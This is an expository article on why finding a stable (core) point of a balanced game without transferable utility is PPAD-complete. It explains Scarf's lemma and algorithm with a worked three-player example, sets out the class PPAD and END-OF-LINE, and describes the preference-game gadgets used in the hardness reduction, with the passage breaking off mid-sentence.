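# The computational complexity of finding stable points in balanced games without transferable utility

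## What is a stable point of a balanced game, and what does it mean to compute one?

Cooperative game theory studies people, firms or states that can make binding agreements, and asks which agreements will hold. An agreement is a stable point if no group of the parties could leave, strike a separate deal and all come out better. The set of all stable points is called the core of the game. Many games have an empty core, but in 1967 the economist Herbert Scarf proved that every game in one large class, the balanced games, has a stable point. Finding a stable point is harder than knowing that one exists. Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009), in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems*, proved that the search is complete for a class of problems named PPAD. A fast general method for it would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method,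 including computing Nash equilibria.

### Coalitions, blocking and the core

N is the set of all players, numbered from 1 to n. A coalition S is any non-empty group of players, possibly all of N. For each coalition, the game specifies the set V(S) of payoff vectors that the coalition can secure by coordinated action. A payoff vector for S lists one number per member, which measures how well that member does. *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) also requires that the coalition be able to secure these vectors regardless of what the players outside S do.

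In a game with non-transferable utility (an NTU game), players cannot transfer payoffs to one another. If Ann and Bob can secure 5 for Ann and 1 for Bob, they cannot necessarily secure 3 each. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) gives a small example in which two people work together but only one of them can receive the fee. Passing on a share incurs a bank charge, so the possible divisions do not all add up to the same total.

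V(S) must also satisfy three conditions. Any vector below an attainable vector is also attainable, because members can always settle for less. V(S) includes its boundary. Finally, the vectors in V(S) that give every member at least what that member could get alone are bounded above.

Let x be a payoff vector that N can attain. A coalition S blocks x if V(S) contains a vector y that gives every member of S strictly more than x does. The core is the set of stable points, meaning the vectors in V(N) that no coalition blocks. Since N is itself a coalition, no vector in V(N) gives every player strictly more than a stable point does.

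*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2026) describes a bus agency with three riders who pay a dollar each. Two live and work downtown, where they can use either a short line or a long, expensive line that also runs through the suburbs. The third rider needs the long line. If the agency spends all three dollars on the long line, everyone has a bus, though perhaps an infrequent one. The downtown riders could instead use their two dollars to run the short line frequently. If both would prefer that, they block the agency's plan, even if the agency has good social reasons for it.

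Games with transferable payoffs are simpler because a single number v(S), the total that S can share out, describes each coalition S. A division of v(N) lies in the core when the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). These conditions are linear inequalities, so when the game is given as an explicit list of every v(S), we can use linear programming, the standard technique for optimising under linear inequalities. It has fast algorithms, which find a core point or show that none exists.

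### A game with three players

Players 1, 2 and 3 each get 0 alone, but any two of them can team up. The pair {1,2} can give 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. The pair {2,3} can give 2 to player 2 and 1 to player 3, and the pair {3,1} can give 2 to player 3 and 1 to player 1. Player 1 therefore prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1.

Suppose for the moment that the three together can do nothing beyond forming one pair and leaving the third player alone.

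| Pair that forms | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 | Coalition that blocks | What the blocking coalition offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | (2, 1, 0) | {2,3} | 2 to player 2, 1 to player 3 |
| {2,3} | (0, 2, 1) | {3,1} | 2 to player 3, 1 to player 1 |
| {3,1} | (1, 0, 2) | {1,2} | 2 to player 1, 1 to player 2 |

In every row, the partner who got only 1 leaves for the player who got nothing, and both gain. The new pair is the next row of the table, so the process never ends. If all three stay alone, any pair blocks. Discarding payoff does not help either, since a coalition that blocks a vector also blocks every vector below it. The core is therefore empty under this supposition.

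### Balanced collections and balanced games

A balanced collection is a family of coalitions with non-negative weights such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. If all the weights are 1, the family is a partition of the players, so Shapley regards balanced collections as generalised partitions. In one of his examples, there are four players, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} each have weight 1/3, and the trio {2,3,4} has weight 2/3. Player 1 belongs only to the three pairs, whose weights sum to 1, and each other player belongs to one pair and the trio, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Bludov and Musin, following Danilov, interpret the weights as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time, a coalition runs when all its members contribute the same amount, and a balanced collection is a timetable that uses all of every player's time.

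In the three-player game, the three pairs form a balanced collection. Each player belongs to exactly two pairs, so if every pair has weight 1/2, the weights of the pairs containing any given player sum to 1.

A game is balanced if any payoff vector attainable by every coalition of some balanced collection is also attainable by all players together. A coalition S can attain a vector if the part of the vector concerning the members of S lies in V(S). In the three-player game, {1,2} can attain a vector only if player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. For {2,3}, the limits are 2 for player 2 and 1 for player 3, and for {3,1} they are 2 for player 3 and 1 for player 1. All three pairs can therefore attain a vector only if no player gets more than 1, so the best such vector is (1, 1, 1). The game is balanced only if all three players together can attain it.

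Suppose they can, so that V(N) consists of (1, 1, 1), the three vectors in the table, and everything below these four. Then (1, 1, 1) is stable. A blocking pair would have to give both of its members more than 1, but the second-named player in each pair can get at most 1. A single player gets 0, and no vector in V(N) gives all three players more than 1. It is also the only stable point. Any vector below it leaves some player with less than 1, and the pair in which that player is named second blocks it by offering the other member 2.

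The condition uses 1 for a player who spends half the time earning 2 and half earning 1, even though that player averages 1.5. Payoffs in an NTU game may be no more than rankings written as numbers, and an average of rankings means nothing. The definition therefore uses only the level that every coalition in the timetable can match. If the three players really could secure 1.5 each, V(N) would be a larger set and N would block (1, 1, 1).

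Shapley shows that ordinary markets satisfy balancedness. In the case without production, each trader brings a bundle of goods, and a mixture of two bundles that a trader ranks above some level also ranks above that level. Suppose each coalition in a balanced collection can, by trading among its own members, lift every member i above a level a(i). Each trader can then be given the weighted average of the bundles they would receive in the coalitions they belong to. The weights of those coalitions sum to 1, so this is a true average and the trader still ranks it above a(i). There are enough goods for this because each coalition uses only what its members brought, scaled by the coalition's weight, and each trader's initial bundle counts exactly once across the collection. The market as a whole can therefore reach the levels a(i), as balancedness requires.

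### Scarf's theorem

In *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967), Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core. According to *Scarf is Ppad-Complete* (2008), the proof is combinatorial, uses no fixed-point theorems, and centres on a statement now called Scarf's lemma.

Bludov and Musin show that every NTU game, balanced or not, has a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in some balanced collection can attain. They call the set of such vectors the fractional core. In the three-player game, (1, 1, 1) is in the fractional core whether or not the three players can achieve anything useful together. Balancedness is used only to guarantee that the whole group can also attain such a vector.

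Bondareva and Shapley showed in the 1960s that a game with transferable payoffs has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced. In NTU games, balancedness is sufficient but not necessary. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) examines a counterexample that Billera published in 1970. Players 1 and 2 can divide a total of 2 between them as they like, all three players together can attain (1, 1, 0) and anything below it, and every other coalition can secure only 0 for its members. The vector (1, 1, 0) is stable because players 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 1 out of a total of 2. But {1,2} and {3}, with weight 1 each, form a balanced collection, and both can attain (2, 0, 0) while all three players together cannot, so the game is not balanced.

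Predtetchinski and Herings let a player's weight within a coalition vary with the payoffs being considered, and obtain a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a stable point to exist. The condition is little help in finding a stable point, because their proof of necessity constructs the weights from one that is already known.

### The game as input to a computer

A program needs a written description of the game to compute a stable point. Thirty players form more than a billion coalitions, most of them irrelevant. Kintali and colleagues therefore let the input list only the coalitions that can do something for their members, each with a finite number of payoff vectors. A listed coalition can secure any of its vectors, or any vector below one of them. An unlisted coalition can secure only 0 for each member. The input omits V(N), which is defined by the rule that N can attain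 a vector exactly when every coalition in some balanced collection can attain it. Every game in this format is therefore balanced, so Scarf's theorem applies. The three-player game takes three lines, one for each pair.

The task is to output one stable point, and in this format it is easy to check a proposed answer. For example, the coalitions that can match (1, 1, 1) are the three pairs, so N can attain it if there are suitable weights a, b and c on {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,1}. Player 1 requires a + c = 1, player 2 requires a + b = 1 and player 3 requires b + c = 1, so each weight is 1/2. In larger games, linear programming finds the weights quickly. We can check whether a coalition blocks the vector by comparing the vector with each entry in the list. N needs no separate test, because if N could make everybody strictly better off, there would be a balanced collection of coalitions that could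 each do the same for their own members.

Linear programming can check a proposed answer but does not find one. In a game with transferable payoffs, each coalition contributes one linear inequality. In an NTU game, each coalition contributes alternative inequalities, only one of which has to hold. For example, {1,2} can offer its members 2 and 1, so it cannot block if player 1 already gets at least 2 or player 2 already gets at least 1. Payoffs of (2, 0) and (0, 1) to these two players both satisfy this condition, but the point halfway between them, (1, 0.5), does not. The unblocked vectors therefore do not form a convex region, which linear programming requires. One could choose which member of each pair to satisfy, but with m pairs on the list there are 2 to the power m ways of choosing.

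Another crude method is to check every vector whose entries are 0 or numbers from the list, because some stable point always has this form. (Take any stable point and the balanced collection that attains it, and raise each player's payoff to the least that the player's coalitions in that collection offer. N can still attain the result, and no coalition can block it because no player's payoff has fallen.) In the three-player game each player's candidates are 0, 1 and 2, which makes 27 vectors to check. With a hundred players and three candidates for each, there are about 5 × 10^47 vectors, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need more than 10^31 years.

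Computer scientists treat an algorithm as feasible if it runs in polynomial time and infeasible otherwise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. Trying every candidate takes exponential time, but this does not prove that the problem is hard, because a faster method may exist. Suppose a hundred players form a ring, and each can pair with the next, getting 2 and leaving the next player 1. A stable point is then easy to find by pairing 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. The odd-numbered players get 2, the most anyone can get, and every other possible pair needs the consent of one of them. The open question is whether some algorithm finds a stable point of every balanced game in polynomial time.

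### Decision problems, search problems and guaranteed answers

NP-completeness, the best-known tool for showing that a problem has no fast algorithm, does not fit here. NP is a class of decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Can these numbers be split into two groups with equal sums?" is in NP because the split itself is such a proof. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

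Every balanced game has a stable point, so the decision problem, whether one exists, is trivial. All the difficulty lies in the search problem, which is to find a stable point.

Finding a stable point is unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would imply NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. If it were NP-hard, one could translate any logical formula into a balanced game and quickly tell from any stable point whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Every balanced game has a stable point, so even a formula that nothing satisfies would yield one, and that point would be a short, checkable proof that the formula has no satisfying assignment. Every "no" in NP would then have a short proof, just as every "yes" does, which is what NP = coNP means. The same argument applies to every search problem whose answers are short, easy to check and certain to exist. These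 are called total search problems, and their class is TFNP.

*Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (Csáji, 2026) compares results on two closely related problems that illustrate the two measures of hardness. In the first, agents rank the groups they could join, and the aim is to choose groups so that no rejected group would suit all its members better. Such a choice may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-complete even when every group takes one member from each of three populations. If agents may instead split themselves fractionally among groups, Scarf's lemma guarantees a stable solution, and finding one is PPAD-complete.

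### END-OF-LINE and the class PPAD

No total search problem is known to be at least as hard as all the others, so complexity theorists classify these problems by why a solution must exist. For the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, the reason is that a path that starts somewhere in a finite graph and never runs into itself must end somewhere.

The problem END-OF-LINE turns this fact into a computational task. It concerns a directed graph, which is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. Every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph can contain only separate paths, closed loops and isolated nodes. One node is known to have an arrow out and none in, which makes it the start of a path. The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends.

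This is hard because the input describes the graph with a small program instead of a list of nodes. The nodes are all the strings of n binary digits, and the program (formally, a pair of Boolean circuits) takes any string and returns the node before it and the node after it, or indicates that there is none. A program of a few pages can thus describe a graph with 2^n nodes.

With n = 3, the graph has only eight nodes and is easy to draw. Suppose arrows lead from 000 to 101 and from 101 to 011, where the path stops. Another arrow leads from 001 to 100. The nodes 010 and 110 point at each other, and 111 stands alone. Given 000 as the known start, 011 is a correct answer, and so are 001 and 100, the two ends of the other path. With n = 200, the graph is too large to draw. One can still follow the path from the known start, using the program to find each next node, and is sure to reach an end,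 but this may take more steps than any computer could perform. The theoretical question is whether one can always do substantially better by reading the program's code and working out where a path must end.

PPAD is the class of total search problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE. A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two polynomial-time procedures. The first turns any input of A into an input of B, and the second turns any solution of that input of B back into a solution of A. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph". The parity argument is that ends of paths come in pairs, so one known end implies another.

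PPAD-hard problems are those to which all of PPAD reduces, and the PPAD-complete problems are the PPAD-hard ones that lie in PPAD themselves. END-OF-LINE is PPAD-complete by definition. Discrete versions of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem are also complete, as is the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. FP is the class of search problems solvable in polynomial time. If any PPAD-complete problem is in FP, then so is all of PPAD. Nobody has proved that this cannot happen, so completeness shows that a problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PPAD, but not that it has no fast algorithm.

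Proving that finding a stable point is PPAD-complete requires reductions in both directions. Scarf's algorithm finds a stable point by following a path from a known start, so, with a rule for giving its steps a direction, it yields a reduction from balanced games to END-OF-LINE. Kintali and colleagues gave the reduction in the other direction, from an arbitrary problem in PPAD to a balanced game.

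## How does Scarf's algorithm find a stable point?

Scarf's algorithm looks for a payoff vector that all the players together can attain and that no coalition blocks. It keeps one set of columns for the first condition, which it tests by fitting weights to coalitions, and another for the second, which it tests by comparing payoffs. It adjusts the two sets in turn until they coincide. Scarf's lemma guarantees that a single set can satisfy both conditions.

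### Scarf's lemma

The lemma concerns two matrices, B and C, and a vector d of m non-negative numbers. Both matrices have m rows and the same number of columns, which is more than m. In a game, the rows are players and each column is a coalition together with one payoff vector that it can secure. B records who belongs to the coalition, and C records how well each player does. As Kintali and colleagues state it, the lemma has three conditions:

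1. The first m columns of B form an identity matrix, so column i has a 1 in row i and 0 everywhere else.
2. The equation Bα = d has a bounded set of solutions α without negative entries.
3. In row i of C, column i has the lowest entry and the other first m columns have the highest. In symbols, c_ii ≤ c_ik ≤ c_ij whenever i and j are different numbers up to m and k is greater than m.

The lemma then guarantees a dominating basis, which is a set J of m columns that is both a feasible basis and an ordinal basis. J is a feasible basis if its columns in B are linearly independent and Bα = d has a non-negative solution that is zero outside J. J is an ordinal basis if it is subordinating, meaning that for every column k there is a row i in which c_ik ≤ c_ij for every j in J.

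### Turning a game into two matrices

Suppose each coalition has a finite list of payoff vectors. Each player i has a column s_i, called a slack, which represents i acting alone. Each payoff vector on a coalition's list also has its own column. In B, a column has a 1 for each member of its coalition and a 0 for everyone else. Every entry of d is 1, so Bα = d holds exactly when the weights α form a balanced collection. No weight can exceed 1, so the solutions are bounded.

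In C, a member's entry is the payoff that the column gives that member. A non-member's entry is an artificial number higher than any payoff the player could get, and the entries for other players' slacks are higher still. Only a member should be able to veto a coalition, and a non-member's high entry prevents that player from doing so.

Take a dominating basis J, and give each player the lowest payoff they receive from any column of J with positive weight. Every coalition with positive weight can attain this payoff vector, and the weights are balanced, so in a balanced game all players together can attain it. No listed coalition blocks the vector. To prove this, take any column k and the row i in which J subordinates it. J gives positive weight to some column containing player i, so c_ik is no higher than a real payoff. Player i must therefore be a member of coalition k, and that coalition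 offers i no more than i already has. To complete the proof of Scarf's theorem, suppose N itself can make everyone better off. We can then move to such an improvement, and no smaller coalition will block the new vector because nobody's payoff has fallen.

The three-player game from the previous section gives six columns: the slacks s1, s2 and s3, and the pairs a = {1,2}, b = {2,3} and c = {3,1}. In each pair, the first-named player gets 2 and the second gets 1.

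| Matrix and row | s1 | s2 | s3 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, player 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, player 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C, player 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C, player 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In C, the entries 0, 1 and 2 are real payoffs, and 3, 4 and 5 are artificial.

### The two pivots

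The algorithm has two moves, each of which swaps one column for another. In a feasible pivot, a chosen column enters a feasible basis and the equations determine which column leaves. *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* (2024) gives the standard test. The entering column of B is written as a combination of the basis columns, with coefficient y_j on column j. If the entering column's weight rises from 0 to t, the weight of column j must fall by t·y_j to keep the equations true. When y_j is positive, that weight reaches zero when t equals the column's present weight divided by y_j. The column with the smallest such ratio leaves, because its weight reaches zero first. At least one y_j must be positive, since otherwise t could grow forever and the solutions would be unbounded.

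The simplex method for linear programming uses the same step, but it chooses the entering column to improve an objective. Scarf's algorithm has no objective, and the ordinal basis determines which column enters.

In an ordinal pivot, by contrast, we choose which column leaves the ordinal basis, and the rankings determine which one enters. Suppose we mark the lowest entry in each row of C among the basis columns. Every basis column must contain a mark, because the basis has to subordinate its own columns. Since there are m basis columns and m marks, each column contains exactly one.

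When a column leaves, the lowest remaining entry in its row is marked. The column containing that entry now has two marks, an old one and a new one. The incoming column must take over one of these two, because taking a mark from any other column would leave that column with none. It must take the old mark, because taking the new one would bring back the column that has just left. Faenza, He and Sethuraman (2023), in *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages*, give the rule for choosing the incoming column. The candidates are the columns that exceed the marked entries in every row except the one with the old mark, and the candidate with the highest entry in that row enters. If a lower candidate entered, the highest one would exceed the marks in every row and the set would no longer be subordinating.

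Both arguments assume there are no ties. Faenza and colleagues note that the algorithm can cycle if two entries in a row of C are equal or two columns reach zero weight together. The usual remedy is to change C and d very slightly. Kintali and colleagues point out that if the changes are small enough, any dominating basis of the altered problem is also a dominating basis of the original.

### A complete run

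In the three-player game, replacing d = (1, 1, 1) by (1.02, 1.00, 1.01) removes the ties. One slack, here s1, serves as the special column. The feasible basis starts as the three slacks. The ordinal basis starts as b, the pair with the highest entry in row 1, and the two slacks other than s1.

| Stage | Feasible basis, with weights | Ordinal basis | Lowest entries in rows 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
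| Start | s1 1.02, s2 1.00, s3 1.01 | b, s2, s3 | 3, 0, 0 |
| After one pivot of each kind | s1 1.02, b 1.00, s3 0.01 | b, c, s3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| After two of each kind | s1 1.01, b 1.00, c 0.01 | a, b, c | 1, 1, 1 |
| After a third feasible pivot | a 0.505, b 0.495, c 0.515 | a, b, c | 1, 1, 1 |

The ordinal basis contains b and the feasible basis does not, so b enters the feasible basis. The members of b are players 2 and 3, so s2 and s3 lose weight at the same rate, and s2 reaches zero first and leaves the feasible basis. Column s2 must then leave the ordinal basis too, so b and s3 remain. Column b has the lowest entry in row 1, as before, and now also in row 2. The incoming column must exceed 2 in row 2 and 0 in row 3. Both s1 and c do, and c enters because it has the higher entry in row 1.

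Next, c enters the feasible basis. Column s3 has a weight of only 0.01, which quickly falls to zero. Once s3 leaves the ordinal basis, b has the lowest entry in both row 2 and row 3. Only s2 and a exceed 1 in both row 1 and row 3, and a has the higher entry in row 2.

The ordinal basis now consists of the three pairs, and a is the only one missing from the feasible basis. If a enters with weight t, the weight on b must fall by t to keep player 2's total fixed, and the weight on c must then rise by t to keep player 3's total fixed. Player 1 is in both a and c, so s1 falls by 2t. It drops from 1.01 to zero when t = 0.505 and leaves the feasible basis, so the two bases coincide.

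With d restored to (1, 1, 1), each pair has weight 1/2. Each player's lowest payoff is 1, so the algorithm has found (1, 1, 1), the game's only stable point. At the intermediate stages, the players cannot attain the vector of lowest entries. In the second row of the table, for example, that vector is (1, 2, 0). No pair blocks it, but player 2 gets 2 only by spending all the available time with player 3, which leaves player 1 alone with 0.

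### Why the path cannot cycle

At every stage before the end, the feasible basis contains the special column, the ordinal basis does not, and the two share their other m − 1 columns. We call such a pair of bases a state. In each state, the ordinal basis has one column that the feasible basis lacks. Exactly one feasible pivot is possible, which brings that column into the feasible basis, and exactly one ordinal pivot, which removes it from the ordinal basis. Both pivots are reversible, so a state in the middle of the path has two neighbours, the one the algorithm came from and the one it goes to next.

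The start is an exception because it has only one neighbour. An ordinal pivot there would remove the only column that is not a slack, and when only slacks remain, the rankings allow just one way to complete the set. Returning to a state in the middle of the path would require a third neighbour, and returning to the start would require a second. Neither exists, so the path never repeats a state. Since there are finitely many states, the path must stop. It can stop only when the special column leaves the feasible basis or enters the ordinal basis, which makes the two bases the same.

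The same argument shows that the number of solutions is odd when there are no ties, as Haxell notes in *Scarf's Lemma and the Stable Paths Problem*. The path from the start leads to one dominating basis, and every other path has a dominating basis at each end, so the total is one plus an even number.

### Giving the path a direction

This is nearly a reduction to END-OF-LINE. The nodes are the states and the dominating bases, and a short program can carry out either pivot. But END-OF-LINE needs directed edges, and the argument so far provides only undirected ones. Given a state in the middle of a path, a program can compute both neighbours, but it cannot determine which is closer to the start without following the path there. Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, observes that the undirected argument places the problem only in PPA, the corresponding class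 for undirected graphs. PPA contains PPAD, and nobody knows whether they are equal.

Kintali and colleagues supply the arrows with a technique of Michael Todd's, which extends a rule that Shapley devised for Nash equilibria in two-player games. For Scarf's algorithm, this means computing the sign of a determinant. Each column of the ordinal basis has the lowest entry in one row, so the order of the rows gives an order for the columns. The feasible basis takes the same order, with the special column replacing the one column that it lacks. The determinant is that of the feasible basis's columns of B, in this order.

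The sign of the determinant changes at every pivot. An ordinal pivot swaps two columns of the feasible basis, which reverses the sign. A feasible pivot also swaps two columns. It replaces the leaving column as well, but this does not affect the sign because the entering column's coefficient y_j on the leaving column is positive. The determinant starts at 1, so the way forward is a feasible pivot when the determinant is positive and an ordinal pivot when it is negative. In the worked run, the determinant is 1 before each feasible pivot and −1 before each ordinal pivot.

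A program can now compute the nodes before and after any given node, which is all that END-OF-LINE requires. The search for a dominating basis is therefore in PPAD, and so is the search for a stable point of a game listed in the format of Kintali and colleagues. In *Oriented Euler Complexes and Signed Perfect Matchings*, von Stengel and Végh (2012) prove in a more general setting that the two ends of such a path always have opposite signs.

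### The starting column can decide the outcome

The algorithm works with any slack as the special column, but the choice can change the result. In the three-player game it cannot, since there is only one stable point. Consider instead three players with these options, where the trio counts as a listed coalition:

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 2 | – |
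| {2,3} | – | 3 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Players 1 and 3 do best in the trio, and player 2 does best with player 3 alone. If the trio forms, the payoffs (2, 1, 2) are stable, because every pair includes player 1 or player 3, who both prefer the trio. If players 2 and 3 pair off, the payoffs (0, 3, 1) are also stable, because both alternatives include player 2, who prefers to pair with player 3.

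Let d be (1.00, 1.02, 1.01) to break ties. With s1 as the special column, column {2,3} enters the feasible basis first and s3 leaves. The trio then enters the ordinal basis because it has the highest entry in row 1 among the candidates. When the trio enters the feasible basis, s1 leaves and the algorithm stops with the trio. With s2 as the special column, the first feasible pivot is the same, but the ordinal pivot selects {1,2}, the candidate with the highest entry in row 2. When {1,2} enters the feasible basis, s2 leaves and the algorithm stops. Once d returns to (1, 1, 1), {1,2} has no weight, so players 2 and 3 pair off. Player 1 gets 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, though the game provides no reason to choose one special column over the other.

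Trying every special column does not always reveal every stable point either. Faenza and colleagues studied marriage markets, in which two groups rank each other and only pairs with one member from each group can form. They proved that, under the usual ways of writing the preferences into C, every matching the algorithm can return gives at least one person the best partner they have in any stable matching. They also constructed markets with exponentially many stable matchings, only two of which have this property. In these markets, the algorithm cannot return any of the stable matchings in between, which might be more natural compromises.

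### The path can be exponentially long

Each pivot is fast, requiring only solving m linear equations or comparing the columns of C, but the number of pivots can be very large. In *Scarf oiks*, Edmonds, Gaubert and Gurvich (2010) constructed a series of examples with 2k columns in which the number of pivots grows exponentially with k. They also showed that Scarf's algorithm is an instance of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, an older path-following method for computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

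Faenza and colleagues note that in such examples another method can find, in polynomial time, the dominating basis at the end of the path. For marriage markets, they also give a tie-breaking rule that keeps the path of Scarf's algorithm short.

### Games with curved boundaries

The matrices need a finite list of payoff vectors for every coalition, and many games do not have one. For example, if two people divide a sum of money and each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, the payoffs they can secure fill a region with a curved edge. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) studies a game with this feature, in which agents can share any fraction of their datasets at a cost. The game is balanced if the benefits are concave and the costs convex, meaning that as agents share more, the marginal benefit of data never rises and the marginal cost of sharing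 never falls. The paper applies Scarf's algorithm by replacing each V(S) with a finite sample of its vectors.

The sample grows quickly with the size of the coalition. With payoffs spaced at 1% of their range, covering the boundary takes about a hundred vectors for a pair, ten thousand for a trio and a hundred million for a group of five. The data-exchange paper therefore restricts its algorithm to coalitions of constant size.

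A stable point of the sampled game is only approximately stable in the original, because a coalition may have a slightly better vector that is not in the sample. Scarf's proof for general games removes this error by taking finer and finer samples. The resulting payoff vectors stay within bounds, so some sequence of them converges. If a coalition could block the limit and give every member a gain of at least some fixed amount, it could also block later vectors in the sequence once the sample spacing was well below that amount. The limit is therefore stable. But a computer does not reach the limit after finitely many pivots, which may be why Martínez Mori and Toriello describe the general existence theorems as topological and not algorithmic. In *A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core*, Van der Heyden avoids sampling by following a path through the original sets, but the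 pieces of that path may be curved, so a computer would in general have to trace them numerically.

An approximately stable point may also be far from every exactly stable one. The same problem arises with fixed points, for which Scarf devised a related algorithm. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), that algorithm finds a weak approximation, a point that the function moves only slightly but that may not be near a true fixed point.

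With finite lists, some stable point always consists of numbers from the list, so a computer can write it down exactly whenever the input consists of fractions. This can fail when the boundaries are curved. Suppose that each of three players gets 0 alone, that any pair can secure payoffs x and y with x² + y² at most 4, and that the three together can attain only what balancedness requires. The only stable point is then (√2, √2, √2). No pair can block only if the squares of any two payoffs sum to at least 4, and a pair can have positive weight only if the squares of its two payoffs sum to at most 4. A player can have positive weight alone only with a payoff of 0. Each of the other two would then need at least 2, which they could get only if both spent all their time with that player, which is impossible. All three pairs must therefore have positive weight, so the squares of any two payoffs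 sum to exactly 4 and each payoff is √2. This number is irrational, so the stable point cannot be written exactly in fractions even though the input contains only whole numbers.

PPAD contains only problems whose solutions have a short written form, so it cannot contain a problem that requires such numbers exactly. The corresponding class for exact solutions, FIXP, consists of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic operations. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022) describes the same division among Nash equilibria. Two-player games have exact equilibria that can be written as fractions, and finding one is PPAD-complete. With more players, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if a small error is allowed and FIXP-complete if the solution must be exact. There seems to be no comparable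 published classification for exactly stable points of games with curved boundaries.

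## Why is finding a stable point PPAD-complete?

Scarf's algorithm reduces the search for a stable point to END-OF-LINE. Completeness also needs a reduction the other way, one that turns every END-OF-LINE problem into a balanced game whose stable points reveal ends of paths. Kintali and colleagues construct it as a chain of search problems:

| Problem | What has to be found |
|---|---|
| END-OF-LINE | An end of a path other than the known start |
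| 3-D BROUWER | A point in a cube around which certain displacements cancel |
| Preference game | Weights that no player can improve by rearranging them |
| Fractional stable matching | A division of agents' time among groups that no group can upset |
| Balanced game | A stable point |

Each problem reduces to the one below it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already shown that 3-D BROUWER is PPAD-complete, as part of their work on Nash equilibria.

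A year earlier, Kintali had used a different method, based on directed graphs, to prove that finding a dominating basis is PPAD-complete. That result alone does not show that finding a stable point of a game is PPAD-complete, because Scarf's lemma applies to many matrices that do not come from games, and games could have been an easy special case.

### Preference games

In a preference game, every player ranks all the players, including itself, and divides a total weight of 1 among them. No player may put more weight on another player than that player puts on itself. Kintali and colleagues illustrate the rule with bloggers who can write original material or copy from one another. Each blogger has favourites, but nobody can copy more from a blog than its owner has written.

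The weights are in equilibrium if no player can move weight from a less preferred player to a more preferred one. In equilibrium, each player therefore goes down its ranking, puts as much weight on each player as the rule allows, and stops when the total reaches 1. A player can put any amount on itself, so it never gets past itself in the ranking, and we can leave out everyone below it. For example, the list (X, Y, Z) describes a player Z who ranks X first, Y second and itself last.

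A player's self-weight is the weight it puts on itself. If X and Y have self-weights x and y with x + y ≤ 1, then Z puts x on X, y on Y, and the remaining 1 − x − y on itself. If x + y exceeds 1, Z's self-weight is 0. Every player has an equation of this kind, and any self-weights that satisfy all the equations determine an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution because the right-hand sides vary continuously with the self-weights and lie between 0 and 1.

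Suppose three players have the preference lists (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), so each would rather copy from the next player than write. Each player's self-weight then equals 1 minus the next player's self-weight. The only solution is 1/2 for all three, which means each player writes half a blog and copies the other half.

### How preference lists compute

These equations are simple, but they are enough to build small groups of players, called gadgets, that do arithmetic and logic. A gadget's inputs are the self-weights of existing players, and its output is the self-weight of a new player.

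| Gadget | Lists of the new players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | N: (X, N) | 1 − x |
| SUM | R1: (X, Y, R1); R: (R1, R) | x + y, or 1 if that is smaller |
| COPY | NOT, applied twice | x |
| DIFF | NOT of the SUM of NOT(X) and Y | x − y, or 0 if that is larger |
| HALF | H1: (X, H1); H2: (H1, H3, H2); H3: (H1, H, H3); H: (H1, H2, H) | x/2 |

In SUM, player R1 has self-weight 1 − x − y, or 0 if that is negative, and R has self-weight 1 minus this amount. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, SUM computes OR, and combining OR with NOT gives AND.

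HALF is the only gadget in the table that needs a loop. H1 has self-weight 1 − x. Players H, H2 and H3 form a ring, and each puts 1 − x on H1 and divides the remaining x between itself and the next player in the ring. The self-weights of any two neighbours must therefore add up to x, so all three equal x/2. The corresponding gadget in Kintali's earlier proof is a ring of five vertices.

We compare x and y with a gadget that computes x − y, followed by a series of gadgets that double the result until any difference of at least a chosen size ε reaches 1. The output is 1 if x exceeds y by ε or more, 0 if x is no greater than y, and a fraction between 0 and 1 otherwise. No gadget can compare perfectly. If one could, we could add a player whose self-weight is 0 whenever it is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is less. That game would have no equilibrium, which is impossible because every preference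 game has one.

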